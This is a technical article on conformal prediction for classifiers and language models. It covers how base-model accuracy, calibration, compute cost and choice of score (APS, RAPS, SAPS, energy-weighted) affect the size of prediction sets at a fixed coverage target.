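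$$\mathbb{E}\,|C(X)| = \sum_{y} \mathbb{E}\Big[\Pr\big(\text{Bin}(n, F(s(X,y))) \le k-1\big)\Big].$$

For the hospital with 19 calibration patients, k is 18. A label that scores worse than half of all true labels almost always enters the set. One that scores worse than 90% of true labels enters 58% of the time, and one that scores worse than 99% enters 1.5% of the time.

The base model affects the formula through F, which describes the scores of true labels, and through the sum over the scores of all labels, most of which are wrong. Sets are small only when wrong labels score much higher than true ones, so a model that gives low scores to true labels will still produce large sets if it also gives low scores to many wrong labels.

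Both quantities in the formula can be estimated from one held-out sample, and the same stored scores can be reused for any target coverage and calibration set size. Dhillon and colleagues tested this with random forests on ten classification datasets. For scores based on predicted probabilities, their estimates of set size were within 0.05 labels of the average over repeated runs. The formula assumes nothing about the model, but for probability scores the intervals they put around the estimates have no formal guarantee.

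Their results also show that sets can be much larger when the score uses only the model's top answer. The crudest score is 0 for the top label and 1 for every other label, so a set contains either one label or all of them. On Landsat, a satellite dataset with six labels, this score gave sets of 4.79 labels on average, compared with 1.02 for the score 1 − p̂.

### Training data and generalisation

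Dhillon and colleagues' formula requires held-out scores. *Generalization and Informativeness of Conformal Prediction* (Zecchin, Park and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds the expected set size using the model's performance on its training data, corrected for how well that performance generalizes to new data. The bound covers many scores, but it is easiest to understand with the crude score.

Let $\hat{P}$ be the training accuracy and $n_{tr}$ the number of training examples. The corrected accuracy is

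$$\tilde{P} = \hat{P} - \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_{tr}}},$$

where β grows at most logarithmically with $n_{tr}$. With high probability over the draw of the training data, accuracy on new inputs is at least this high. If $\tilde{P}$ is above the target, then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,|C(X)| \le 1 + (K-1)\,e^{-n\, d(1-\alpha \,\|\, \tilde{P})}, \qquad d(a \,\|\, b) = a \ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

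The function d measures how far the corrected accuracy lies from the target, and n is again the number of calibration examples. The second term is the risk that an unlucky calibration set contains too many errors, which would force the method to return every label. For K = 100 and a 90% target, the bound gives these average set sizes:

| Corrected accuracy | 100 calibration examples | 1,000 calibration examples |
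|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13.5 | 1.0 |
| 92% | 77.8 | 8.9 |
| 89% | 100 | 100 |

More calibration data reduces the bound on set size exponentially fast, but only if the model is accurate enough. If its accuracy is below the target, the bound is the whole label space, however much calibration data there is. Zecchin and colleagues argue that the exponential rate justifies the common practice of using most labelled data for training. They also trained logistic regression models on 100 or 500 images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and then calibrated them. The set sizes broadly followed the pattern predicted by the bound, except in a narrow range of targets.

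The bound is numerically loose. If accuracy on new inputs is 92%, the exact formula gives about 2.3 labels with 1,000 calibration examples, compared with 8.9 in the table. The correction can be a bigger problem. It increases with how strongly the trained weights depend on the particular training set, measured in nats, the natural-logarithm unit of information. With 50,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the correction subtracts 4.3 percentage points even if the weights do not depend on the training set at all. If the dependence is 1,000 nats, it subtracts 47 points, which makes the bound useless.

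The bound also assumes that the gap between training and test performance shrinks at the usual statistical rate. Zecchin and colleagues show that this holds for some randomised training methods, such as gradient descent with added noise and differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example. The bound is therefore more useful as evidence for the direction of the effect than for choosing a network.

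### Set size and the information in the input

Even a perfect model cannot give small sets if the input leaves the label uncertain. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the standard measure of that uncertainty. It is zero when the input determines the label and ln K when all K labels remain equally likely. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (Correia, Massoli and colleagues, 2024) connects this entropy to set size through list decoding, a problem from communication theory in which the receiver of a garbled message returns a list of candidates instead of one guess.

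The simplest of their results comes from asking how much information someone would need to identify the true label once they have the prediction set. They first need to know whether the label is in the set, which takes at most $h(\alpha) = -\alpha\ln\alpha - (1-\alpha)\ln(1-\alpha)$. If it is, they need to pick it out from |C| candidates. If it is not, which happens at most a share α of the time, they need to pick it out from at most K. The total cannot be less than the entropy, so

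$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ln |C(X)|\big] \ge H(Y \mid X) - h(\alpha) - \alpha \ln K,$$

where an empty set counts as one label.

For 100 labels and a 90% target, the last two terms add up to 0.79. If each input leaves ten equally likely labels, the entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, and the bound requires an average set of at least 4.6 labels, while the true minimum is nine. The bound is much tighter at a 99% target, where it gives 9.0 labels and the true minimum is 9.9. When the entropy is below 0.79, about the uncertainty of two equally likely labels, the bound at the 90% target requires only that sets have at least one label.

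The bound assumes nothing about the model beyond its coverage. Correia and colleagues acknowledge that the bound's tightness is hard to judge on real data, where H(Y | X) is unknown. For one test, they grouped the outputs of image classifiers into 32 or 256 clusters to estimate an entropy. A refined bound that uses the model's probabilities came fairly close to the measured set sizes when α was small. They also turned their bounds into training objectives.

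The bound has a second form that depends on the base model. If the method builds its sets only from the model's output, the relevant entropy is the uncertainty left after seeing that output. This is never lower than the uncertainty left after seeing the input, and it is higher if the network discards useful information. A photograph may show whether an animal is a frog or a toad, but if the network's output no longer reflects the difference, no score computed from that output can recover it.

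Entropy is still an imperfect guide to set size. Zhang and Bates prove that the ordinary measure of information gained from an input is an average of their measure over every cut-off from 0 to 1, whereas set size depends mainly on cut-offs near the calibrated one. In their 40-label experiment, choosing features by the ordinary measure gave sets of 2.45 labels, compared with 2.24 when choosing by set size.

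### Three ways a model can be weak

People call a base model weak for different reasons, which have different remedies. The too-cautious model from the clinic had poor confidence. Two more models show the other weaknesses. One estimates the probabilities perfectly on typical scans but swaps those of B and C on atypical ones, giving (0.50, 0.10, 0.40), so its ranking is wrong. The other receives no scan, only facts that don't help distinguish the patients, and gives everyone the correct overall frequencies, (0.71, 0.22, 0.07). All four models have a 90% target.

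| Base model | Typical scan | Atypical scan | Coverage | Set size | H_λ | D_λ | ε/λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | {A} | {A, B} | 91% | 1.5 | 1.73 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Poor confidence | {A, B, C} | {A, B} | 95% | 2.5 | 1.86 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Wrong ranking | {A} | {A, B, C} | 96% | 2.0 | 2.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| No scan | {A, B} | {A, B} | 93% | 2.0 | 2.32 | 0 | 0.32 |

D_λ is zero for the model with the wrong ranking because its sets have to include C before they can reach B, which lowers the cut-off to 0.10. C does belong in the set at that cut-off, so the mistake instead raises H_λ and pushes coverage above the target. Set sizes at equal coverage are a fair way to rank models against each other, but D_λ is not, because each model has its own cut-off.

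Poor confidence is the weakness that post-hoc methods can repair. In the clinic, the output (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) always comes from a typical scan, so a correction that mapped it to (0.92, 0.04, 0.04), and also corrected the output for atypical scans, would cut the sets from 2.5 labels to 1.5 without retraining. Temperature scaling could not make both corrections, because typical scans need much sharper probabilities while atypical ones need less confidence in A. Training for calibration also targets poor confidence.

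Rescaling confidence cannot fix a wrong ranking because it keeps each input's labels in the same order. A more flexible correction could learn from labelled examples to swap B and C, but with 1,000 labels there are far too many possible swaps to learn from a typical calibration set. The usual remedies are to retrain the model, replace it with a stronger one, or pass difficult inputs to a larger model.

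If the input carries too little information, none of these helps, and the developer has to find better inputs. Correia and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 labels fall into 20 broader groups. At a 99% target, a standard classifier returned 19.7 labels on average. When they also supplied the correct group for every image, the average fell to 10.3. They trained one extra layer to combine the two sources and left the classifier unchanged. Extra inputs do not always help. In Zhang and Bates's analysis, with ample calibration data, extra features do not enlarge a perfect model's sets on average, but a model that uses them badly can produce larger sets.

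Whether a model lacks information or uses it badly depends on the inputs available to the models it is compared with. The clinic's fourth model has an error of 0.41 labels, instead of zero, when compared with a model that has access to the scan. On real data, the most direct test is to run a stronger model on the same inputs. If its sets are smaller at the same coverage, the inputs contained information that the original model used badly.

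## How much do stronger models shrink the sets, and at what inference cost?

On ImageNet, replacing a common image classifier with one that needs slightly more compute can cut the average prediction set by more than half. Moving to a model that needs almost three times the compute removes only about another fifth. With language models, the sets shrink less when a task has few labels. On one two-label task, the average set had 1.99 labels with a small model and 1.84 with a model that had 30 times as many parameters.

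### Sixteen image classifiers at the same coverage

Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, calibrated 16 publicly available networks on ImageNet (1,000 labels) with a 95% coverage target. The set sizes below come from RAPS, a score that penalises labels far down the model's ranking. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true label is among the model's five most probable.

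| Model | Accuracy | Top-5 accuracy | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNet_v2 | 69.4% | 88.3% | 19.63 |
| ResNet18 | 69.8% | 89.1% | 15.16 |
| VGG11 | 70.4% | 89.8% | 13.42 |
| VGG13 | 71.6% | 90.4% | 11.83 |
| ResNet34 | 73.3% | 91.4% | 9.94 |
| VGG16 | 73.4% | 91.5% | 9.06 |
| VGG19 | 74.2% | 91.8% | 8.85 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.9% | 92.5% | 8.52 |
| ResNet50 | 76.1% | 92.9% | 4.16 |
| ResNet101 | 77.4% | 93.6% | 3.60 |
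| ResNet152 | 78.3% | 94.0% | 3.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | 81.1% | 95.3% | 4.10 |
| Swin_t | 81.5% | 95.8% | 3.64 |
| Swin_s | 83.2% | 96.4% | 3.13 |
| EfficientNet_b4 | 83.4% | 96.6% | 4.87 |
| EfficientNet_v2_m | 85.1% | 97.2% | 5.16 |

From ShuffleNet to ResNet152, sets get smaller with each increase in model accuracy. This pattern does not hold above ResNet152. Swin_s is five points more accurate than ResNet152, but its sets are only 0.1 labels smaller. EfficientNet_v2_m is the most accurate network in the table, yet its sets are larger than those of ResNet50, which is nine points less accurate. ResNet50 and ViT-B/32 differ by only 0.2 points in accuracy, but ViT-B/32's sets are twice as large.

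EfficientNet_v2_m probably ranks labels well but assigns them poor probabilities. Always returning its five most probable labels would give 97.2% coverage, whereas its calibrated sets average 5.16 labels and aim for only 95%. RAPS should be able to avoid this. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) introduced the score in *Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction* and proved that, with the right penalty, it does at least as well as sets of a fixed size. Akhavan Attar and colleagues tuned the softmax temperature but used the same penalty for all 16 networks, and it may not suit this one. If so, a developer could remove some of the extra labels by tuning the penalty, without changing the model.

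Older set sizes are hard to compare with these. In the 2020 tests, at a 90% coverage target, the network ResNeXt-101 returned an average of 19 labels with the APS score and 2 with the later RAPS score. In the 2026 table, the two scores average almost the same over the 16 networks, 7.98 labels for APS and 8.02 for RAPS, probably because the researchers tuned the temperature separately for each score. Average set size varies much more between networks, from about 3 labels to about 20.

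The benefit of a stronger model also depends on the coverage target. With RAPS, ResNet50's sets averaged 1.8 labels at 90% coverage, 4.2 at 95% and about 37 at 99%. If every set must contain at least one label, a stronger model can shrink these sets by at most 0.8 labels on average at 90%, but by up to about 36 at 99%.

Some tasks stay hard for any model. Many of the scenes photographed in Places365, which has 365 categories, plausibly fit several categories, and a larger network cannot remove that ambiguity. With the score 1 − p̂ and 90% coverage, a ResNet50's sets averaged 6.2 labels on Places365. The same architecture and score gave an average of 1.5 on ImageNet, which has almost three times as many labels.

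### The compute behind each removed label

MMClassification's *Model Zoo Summary*, a list of trained networks from an open-source image library, gives the number of operations that each ResNet performs on one image. An operation here is one multiplication and one addition. Combining these counts with the RAPS set sizes gives the extra compute for each label that the next larger network removes from the average set:

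| Model | Billion operations per image | Set size | Extra billion operations per label removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 1.82 | 15.16 | |
| ResNet34 | 3.68 | 9.94 | 0.36 |
| ResNet50 | 4.12 | 4.16 | 0.08 |
| ResNet101 | 7.85 | 3.60 | 6.7 |
| ResNet152 | 11.58 | 3.25 | 10.7 |

Moving from ResNet34 to ResNet50 adds 12% more operations and removes 58% of the labels from the prediction sets. The other two scores in the 2026 comparison show the same drop, so it is not an artefact of RAPS. Moving from ResNet50 to ResNet101 adds 91% more operations and removes 13% of the labels, so each removed label takes nearly 90 times as much extra compute as in the previous step.

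ResNet34 is built from blocks of two layers, while ResNet50 uses blocks of three, the first of which compresses the data before it reaches the layer that needs the most computation. This makes ResNet50 deeper and gives it richer output features for almost the same number of operations.

Using more compute does not guarantee smaller sets. VGG19, from 2014, needs roughly 20 billion operations per image, about five times as many as ResNet50, and its sets are twice as large. Replacing an older network can therefore shrink the sets and lower running costs. Within a family of good modern networks, the compute needed rises quickly as the sets get smaller.

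### Language models on multiple-choice tests

Sets have less room to shrink when a question has only a few options. *Empirical Bayes Conformal Prediction for Vision and Language Models* (2026) tested four language models on benchmarks such as MMLU, whose questions have four options each. With ordinary conformal prediction, the average set contained 2.56 options for LLaMA 3B, 2.47 for Mistral, 2.24 for Phi 3.5 and 2.07 for Qwen 7B, so even Qwen 7B ruled out only about half the options. *Conformal P-Value in Multiple-Choice Question Answering Tasks with Provable Risk Control* (2025) reports that Vicuna-7B consistently returned the largest sets on MMLU, while the other models' sets were similar in size.

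More parameters do not guarantee small sets. *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) tests Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters on the CosmosQA and HellaSwag benchmarks. Standard scores gave sets of roughly 1.3 to 6.0 labels, depending on the setting. A different score reduced this to 1.0–1.3 for both models. In one setting with partly reworded questions, the 32-billion-parameter model's coverage with the simple score 1 − p̂ fell to 86%, below the 90% target.

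With two labels, a stronger model barely shrinks the sets until it becomes quite accurate. Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, tested models on RTE, a task where the model decides whether one text follows from another. Their method, CONFIDE, scores a label by comparing the model's internal representation of the input with those of training examples with and without that label. The sets averaged 1.99 labels for BERT-tiny, which has about 4 million parameters, and 1.84 for RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million. These averages cover only correct predictions, so they leave out the inputs where the models did worst.

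A rough calculation shows why the difference is so small. Suppose a model has accuracy a, which is below 95%, and is equally confident in all its answers. To reach 95% coverage, it has to return both labels for some of the inputs, and its average set size is

$$1 + \frac{0.95 - a}{1 - a}.$$

BERT-tiny's 57% accuracy on this task would give an average set size of 1.88 labels. RoBERTa-base, at 72%, would give 1.82, and RoBERTa-large, at 81%, would give 1.74. RoBERTa-large has 355 million parameters, almost 90 times as many as BERT-tiny, but its sets would be just 0.14 labels smaller on average. The sets get close to one label only if the accuracy approaches the target or if the model's confidence indicates which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

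Average set size can also hide a small model's poor performance on one label. On BoolQ, a yes/no question dataset, BERT-tiny answered "true" to 906 of the 1,237 questions whose correct answer was "false". Overall coverage looked about right, but coverage of the "false" questions was far too low. Vellore and Jha reduced the gap by giving each label its own threshold, but did not eliminate it.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) shows that a valid prediction set can give a doctor little information. It compares Qwen with Jais, a model built for Arabic. Coverage was within 0.006 of the target in all 24 settings. But at 90% coverage, Qwen's sets contained 63% of the options in English and 78% in Arabic, and Jais's sets contained 86% and 89%. Qwen's sets included every option for 25% of the English questions and 40% of the Arabic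 ones, compared with 55% and 67% for Jais.

In these tests, the more accurate model produced smaller prediction sets, even in the language the other model was built for. The gap between languages is harder to interpret because the English and Arabic questions come from different exams, and one exam may be harder.

### Language models with free-form answers

An open-ended question has no fixed label space. Researchers usually create one by sampling several answers from the model and grouping those that mean the same thing into one label. The prediction set then contains the sampled answers that pass the threshold.

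In this setting, a model can improve without producing smaller sets. *TECP* (2025) drew ten answers per question from models ranging from Qwen2.5-3B to Vicuna-13B. At a 90% coverage target, the sets contained about nine of the ten candidates for every model, but coverage was higher for the larger models.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) warns against comparing set sizes when coverage differs. It tests Qwen3-8B at a 90% coverage target. On AmbigQA, the sets averaged 1.30 answers, but only 66.7% of them contained a correct one. On TriviaQA, they averaged about 1.8 answers, with 81.1% coverage. A stronger model with larger sets and 90% coverage could easily be the better choice.

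Sampling makes such shortfalls likely. If the model never produces the right answer, no threshold can put it in the set.

### Pre-training on the right data

A model can be stronger without being larger. *Uncertainty of Vision Medical Foundation Models* (Huang and Razavian, 2026) compares networks that all use the ViT-Large architecture, so they need about the same compute per image. Some were pretrained on everyday photographs, and others on retinal images, microscope images of tissue (histopathology) or chest X-rays. Huang and Razavian kept each network fixed and trained only one linear layer on top of it for each of nine medical datasets.

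The histopathology network UNI and the X-ray network Rad-DINO produced much smaller sets than the other networks. RETFound, which was trained on retinal images, improved on the general networks only slightly in most cases. The reductions in set size roughly match the gains in accuracy. On TCGA, a tissue dataset with about 30 types of cancer, UNI classified 81.6% of images correctly, compared with 70.0% for DINOv2, a general network. On the retinal dataset APTOS2019, RETFound reached 90.6% and the best network from outside the field reached 90.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

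Rad-DINO is the cleanest comparison because it uses the same training method as DINOv2, but on chest X-rays instead of internet images. On one X-ray dataset, its Brier score (the squared error of its probabilities; lower is better) was 0.10, compared with 0.43 for DINOv2.

The retinal network, RETFound, may have done worse because it learned from only 1.6 million images, compared with UNI's 100 million. Two of the three retinal datasets also have only 336 and 329 training images, so their results are noisy. Huang and Razavian found no clear trend with the source of the pre-training data across all networks and datasets, so the evidence for specialised pre-training comes mostly from UNI and Rad-DINO. They also found that temperature scaling and label smoothing, which trains the model on slightly softened labels, did not make the sets smaller, even when they improved confidence calibration.

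A hospital that downloads one of these networks gets smaller prediction sets at no extra running cost. Whoever collected the 100 million tissue images and trained the network on them has already paid for that work, but fields without such a network would still have to pay for their own data collection and training.

### What makes inference expensive

A model's parameters take up memory, while its operations take up time and energy. In PyTorch's list of trained image classifiers, AlexNet has 61.1 million parameters and performs 0.71 billion operations per image. ResNet50 has fewer than half as many parameters but performs almost six times as many operations, because it applies the same weights at many positions in the image. ConvNeXt-Base has more of both than either model, with 88.6 million parameters and 15.36 billion operations.

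Memory is often the tighter limit for language models. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 GB at 16 bits each. Quantisation stores the parameters with fewer bits, reducing this to 7 GB at 8 bits and 3.5 GB at 4 bits. It also changes the model's probabilities, and therefore its scores. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) isolates this effect by running the same model at 16, 8 and 4 bits with the same prompts, labels and calibration questions. A developer who calibrates the 16-bit model and then deploys the 4-bit one has no coverage guarantee, because the threshold comes from a different scoring function. Recalibrating on the quantised model restores the guarantee.

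The score can use more memory than the model, as in CONFIDE, which has to store representations of its training examples. Vellore and Jha ran out of GPU memory with RoBERTa-large on long texts when they kept the representation of every token. With 512 tokens and 1,024 numbers per token, one example takes about 2 MB, so 10,000 examples take about 21 GB, compared with about 1.4 GB for the model at the same precision. Keeping a single summary vector per example reduces the storage by a factor of 512.

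Latency, the time a user waits for an answer, does not always grow with total compute. The layers of a network have to run one after another, so a deeper network usually takes longer. Separate models or samples can run at the same time on different machines, so the user waits only for the slowest one, but the developer pays for all of them.

The simplest example is an ensemble, which passes each input through several models and averages their probabilities. Running 50 models takes about ten times as much compute as running 5. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) tested both sizes on text classification, using language models with 17 million to 770 million parameters. With no calibration, the larger ensemble assigned better probabilities. *JUCAL* then fitted two numbers on held-out data, one to adjust the confidence of each model and one to adjust how strongly the models disagree.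 After this, the ensemble of 5 gave smaller sets than the temperature-scaled ensemble of 50 on most of the datasets, at coverage targets of 99% or more. Fine-tuning the models had taken 3,800 GPU hours, while fitting the two numbers took a few minutes on an ordinary processor. So at least some of the benefit of the other 45 models was a correction that the developer could have made with very little compute.

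Language models add further computation, and the amount depends on what the developer can see. If the model's probabilities are available and the options are single letters, one pass scores all of them. If the labels are phrases, the model has to score each one word by word, so the work grows with K. If the provider returns only text, the developer has to sample repeatedly to estimate which answers are likely. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which samples the same number of answers for every calibration question and every new question. With ten samples, 1,000 calibration questions take 10,000 generated answers, and each later question takes ten more. The developer also has to work out which answers mean the same thing, which takes 45 comparisons per question if every pair is checked.

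A stronger model can save some of this cost because it needs fewer samples. Suppose each sampled answer is right with probability p, independently of the others. Then M samples include at least one right answer with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^M.$$

To have a 90% chance of at least one correct answer, a model whose samples are each correct with probability p = 0.05 needs 45 samples, and a model with p = 0.2 needs 11. If the stronger model costs four times as much per answer, the two cost about the same per question. In practice p varies from question to question, and on some questions it is zero, so more samples can't always make up for a weaker model.

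### The cost of a decision

Someone or something usually has to check the labels in a prediction set, for example a doctor who orders a test for each possible disease. Let c be the compute cost of one query and h the cost of checking one label. The average cost of a decision is then

$$c + h \cdot \mathbb{E}\,|C(X)|.$$

Suppose a weak model costs 0.1 cents per query and returns 8 labels, while a strong model costs 1 cent and returns 2 at the same coverage, and each returned label must be checked. The strong model costs 0.9 cents more to run but saves six checks, so it is cheaper overall when a check costs more than 0.9/6 = 0.15 cents. If a check is a database lookup that costs 0.01 cents, the total per decision is 0.18 cents with the weak model and 1.02 cents with the strong one. If a check costs 5 cents, the totals are 40.1 and 11 cents.

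For two models with costs $c_1 < c_2$ and average set sizes $S_1 > S_2$, the break-even point is

$$h^* = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{S_1 - S_2}.$$

A person who earns $30 an hour costs about 0.83 cents per second, and we can use this rate to convert the break-even cost into time. The table gives illustrative cases. The last row assumes a rented graphics processor that costs $2 an hour and performs ten trillion operations per second.

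| Case | Extra compute cost | Labels saved | Break-even cost per check | Same cost in a person's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query to each model, as above | 0.9 cents | 6 | 0.15 cents | 0.2 seconds |
| Ten sampled answers from each model | 9 cents | 6 | 1.5 cents | 1.8 seconds |
| One query, but only half a label saved | 0.9 cents | 0.5 | 1.8 cents | 2.2 seconds |
| ResNet152 instead of ResNet50 | 0.00004 cents | 0.91 | 0.00005 cents | 0.00005 seconds |

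For image classifiers of this size, compute costs almost nothing compared with a person's time. Even the expensive step to ResNet152 is worth it if a person spends any noticeable time on each label. Compute matters when a program does the checking, when the network runs on a phone or camera with a small battery, or when the user needs an answer within milliseconds. With large language models, the two costs are closer, especially if the developer has to sample answers or the task has so few options that a stronger model can shorten the set by only half a label.

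The formula counts every label in the set, which is right for a doctor who has to rule out each disease. But someone who recognises the right label on sight can go down the list from the most probable label and stop when they find it. Their effort depends on the rank of the true label, and a stronger model saves them less than the set sizes suggest.

If nobody checks sets with only one label, the cost of checking is closer to h times the average set size minus one. This subtracts the same amount for both models, so the break-even point stays the same, but the relative savings are much larger. Heiss and colleagues point out that reducing the average set size from 1.2 to 1.1 labels can halve the cost of human intervention in this case.

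The formula also assumes equal coverage. If coverage differs, it needs an extra term for the cost of a miss, which in medicine may far exceed all the other costs combined.

### Do people decide better with smaller sets?

The cost formula treats each label as a fixed amount of work, but people also use the set as information. Huang and Razavian cite *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, a 2024 randomised trial by Cresswell and colleagues, as evidence that sets can help people. In the trial, people given conformal prediction sets made more accurate decisions than people given fixed-size sets with the same coverage.

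Conformal sets vary in size, so people can use them to judge how hard a case is as well as which answers are possible. A set of one label suggests an easy case, and a set of six suggests one that deserves more thought. A model with a slightly larger average set could therefore be more helpful than one with a smaller average, if its sets separate easy cases from hard ones better. The trial compared kinds of sets, not weaker and stronger models, so it didn't measure how much accuracy people gain for each label that a better model removes.

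People may also trust small sets too much. In *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, Qwen's sets reached the 90% target overall, but its one-option sets were correct only 86.7% of the time in English and 78.1% in Arabic. A doctor who accepted every one-option answer without checking would therefore be wrong more often than the expected 10%. Measuring coverage by set size, as Angelopoulos and Bates recommend, would reveal this before a hospital stops checking one-option answers to save money.

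## Can the sets of a fixed model be made smaller?

A fixed model's prediction sets can often be made smaller by half or more, usually with almost no extra compute. On ImageNet with a 90% coverage target, a ResNet50 returned 9.06 labels on average with one popular score. Refitting the softmax temperature, a single number that rescales the logits, cut this to 4.79 without changing the weights. A developer can also change the score or put a small trainable module on top of the model. Some of the largest reported gains are measured against a weak baseline and shrink when the baseline improves.

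### Scores built from the probabilities

A score ranks all input-label pairs, and calibration determines how far down this ranking the prediction sets extend. Two scores that rank the pairs identically therefore give identical sets.

The table applies four scores to the two hospital patients from earlier, called the clear case and the unclear case. RAPS and SAPS use a weight for the label's rank, set here to 0.2 for illustration.

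| Case | Disease | Probability | Probability score | APS | RAPS | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Clear | D | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Clear | A | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| Clear | C | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.30 |
| Unclear | B | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Unclear | D | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
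| Unclear | A | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Unclear | C | 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.95 |

The probability score, one minus the label's probability, gives the smallest sets on average if the probabilities are right. However, most of its misses fall on hard inputs, where extra coverage takes the most labels. Suppose half of the patients have an obvious disease, with probability 1, and the other half look like the unclear case. The sets always contain the true disease for obvious patients, so covering 80% of the unclear ones is enough for 90% coverage overall. With random tie-breaking, the average set has about 1.9 diseases, but one unclear patient in five gets a set without the true disease.

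APS, short for adaptive prediction sets, aims for equal coverage on every input. It sorts the labels by probability and gives each label the sum of the probabilities down to its own position. The table counts the label's own probability in full. The usual version counts only a random fraction of it:

$$s(x,y) = \hat{p}_{(1)} + \dots + \hat{p}_{(r-1)} + u\,\hat{p}_{(r)},$$

where r is the rank of label y and u is a random number between 0 and 1. If the probabilities are right, the threshold for 90% coverage is 0.90. In the clear case, B and D add up to exactly 0.90. In the unclear case, B, D and A add up to 0.85, and the random term lets C in a third of the time, which supplies the missing 0.05. In the hospital with obvious and unclear patients, both groups now get 90% coverage, and the average set grows from 1.9 to 2.1 diseases.

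APS produces much larger sets when there are many labels and the probabilities are imperfect. Suppose a network gives its top label a probability of 0.80 and spreads the other 0.20 evenly over 999 labels. To reach a threshold of 0.90, the set must include about 500 labels, nearly all of them implausible.

RAPS, the regularised version, adds a penalty of λ for each rank beyond a chosen position:

$$s_{\text{RAPS}}(x,y) = s_{\text{APS}}(x,y) + \lambda \max(0,\, r - k_{\text{reg}}).$$

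With λ = 0.01 and $k_{\text{reg}} = 1$, the same threshold would limit the list to ten labels, although calibration would then set a somewhat higher threshold. In the table, the penalty makes labels enter the sets almost in order of rank. With a threshold that admits six of the eight labels, each patient's set contains three diseases, so the sets no longer show which patient is the harder case.

Huang, Xi and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Deep Classifier via Label Ranking*, asked whether the probability values help at all. They replaced every probability in APS with the same constant, which leaves only the rank. On one network, Inception, the average ImageNet set fell from 88.18 labels to 6.33. With plenty of calibration data, the size of these sets depends only on accuracy. Let $A_k$ be the share of inputs whose true label is among the top k, and choose k so that $A_k \ge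 1-\alpha > A_{k-1}$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|C(X)| = k - 1 + \frac{1-\alpha-A_{k-1}}{A_k - A_{k-1}}.$$

If the top two labels include the true one 86% of the time and the top three include it 91% of the time, meeting a 90% target takes 2.8 labels on average. Whether an image gets two or three labels is random and doesn't depend on how clear the image is.

Their own score, SAPS, restores some information about difficulty by keeping the top probability:

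$$s_{\text{SAPS}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} u\,\hat{p}_{(1)} & \text{if } r = 1, \\ \hat{p}_{(1)} + (r-2+u)\,\lambda & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

When the model is confident about an input, the scores start higher, so fewer labels fall under the threshold. If six of the eight labels in the table fall under it, SAPS returns two diseases in the clear case and four in the unclear one.

Huang and colleagues compared the three scores on 12 networks after ordinary temperature scaling. The average set sizes were:

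| Dataset and target | APS | RAPS | SAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 90% | 20.95 | 3.29 | 2.98 |
| ImageNet, 95% | 44.67 | 8.57 | 7.55 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% | 7.88 | 2.99 | 2.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 90% | 1.97 | 1.79 | 1.63 |

The gain is large with 1,000 labels and small with ten. Much of the gap to APS also comes from APS's sensitivity to the temperature, since APS and RAPS gave sets of almost equal size in the comparison of 16 networks that tuned the temperature for each score.

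Coverage was still uneven when the sets were smaller. Huang and colleagues grouped images by set size and recorded the largest shortfall from the target in any group. On ImageNet, the shortfall averaged 0.53 for RAPS and 0.40 for SAPS, so in the worst group only about 37% of RAPS sets and 50% of SAPS sets contained the true label, instead of 90%. Some of these groups probably contain very few images, which exaggerates the shortfall. With five broad size groups, it was still large, at 0.28 for RAPS and 0.23 for SAPS.

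### Energy-based scores

All of these scores start from softmax probabilities, which discard one piece of information. Adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities exactly as they were, although larger logits often mean that the input resembles the training data. Akhavan Attar and colleagues recover this information with the free energy F, a quantity from physics that they compute from the logits $f_k(x)$:

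$$-F(x) = \ln \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}, \qquad w(x) = \frac{\ln(1+e^{-\beta F(x)})}{\beta}, \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x,y) = w(x)\,s(x,y).$$

The weight w(x) is the same for every label of an input, the base score s can be APS, RAPS or SAPS, and β is a constant. Suppose two patients both have the probabilities of the clear case, but −F is 10 for one and 5 for the other. With β = 1, the weight multiplies their APS scores by about 10 and 5. If the threshold is 9.2, the patient with the larger logits gets {B, D} and the other gets all four diseases. For two CIFAR-100 images, the network's confidence was 1.0 and 0.998, but −F was 32.5 and 14.1. The network classified the first image correctly and ranked the true label of the second 27th.

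For a ResNet50 on ImageNet at 90% coverage, the energy term barely changed the size of APS sets (1.60 labels to 1.66) or RAPS sets (1.77 to 1.76). At 99%, it cut APS sets from 39.1 labels to 32.9 and SAPS sets from 36.0 to 30.2. It also helped when the training data had many examples of some labels and few of others. On a version of CIFAR-100 with this imbalance, it cut APS sets from 17.2 labels to 13.3 at a 95% coverage target.

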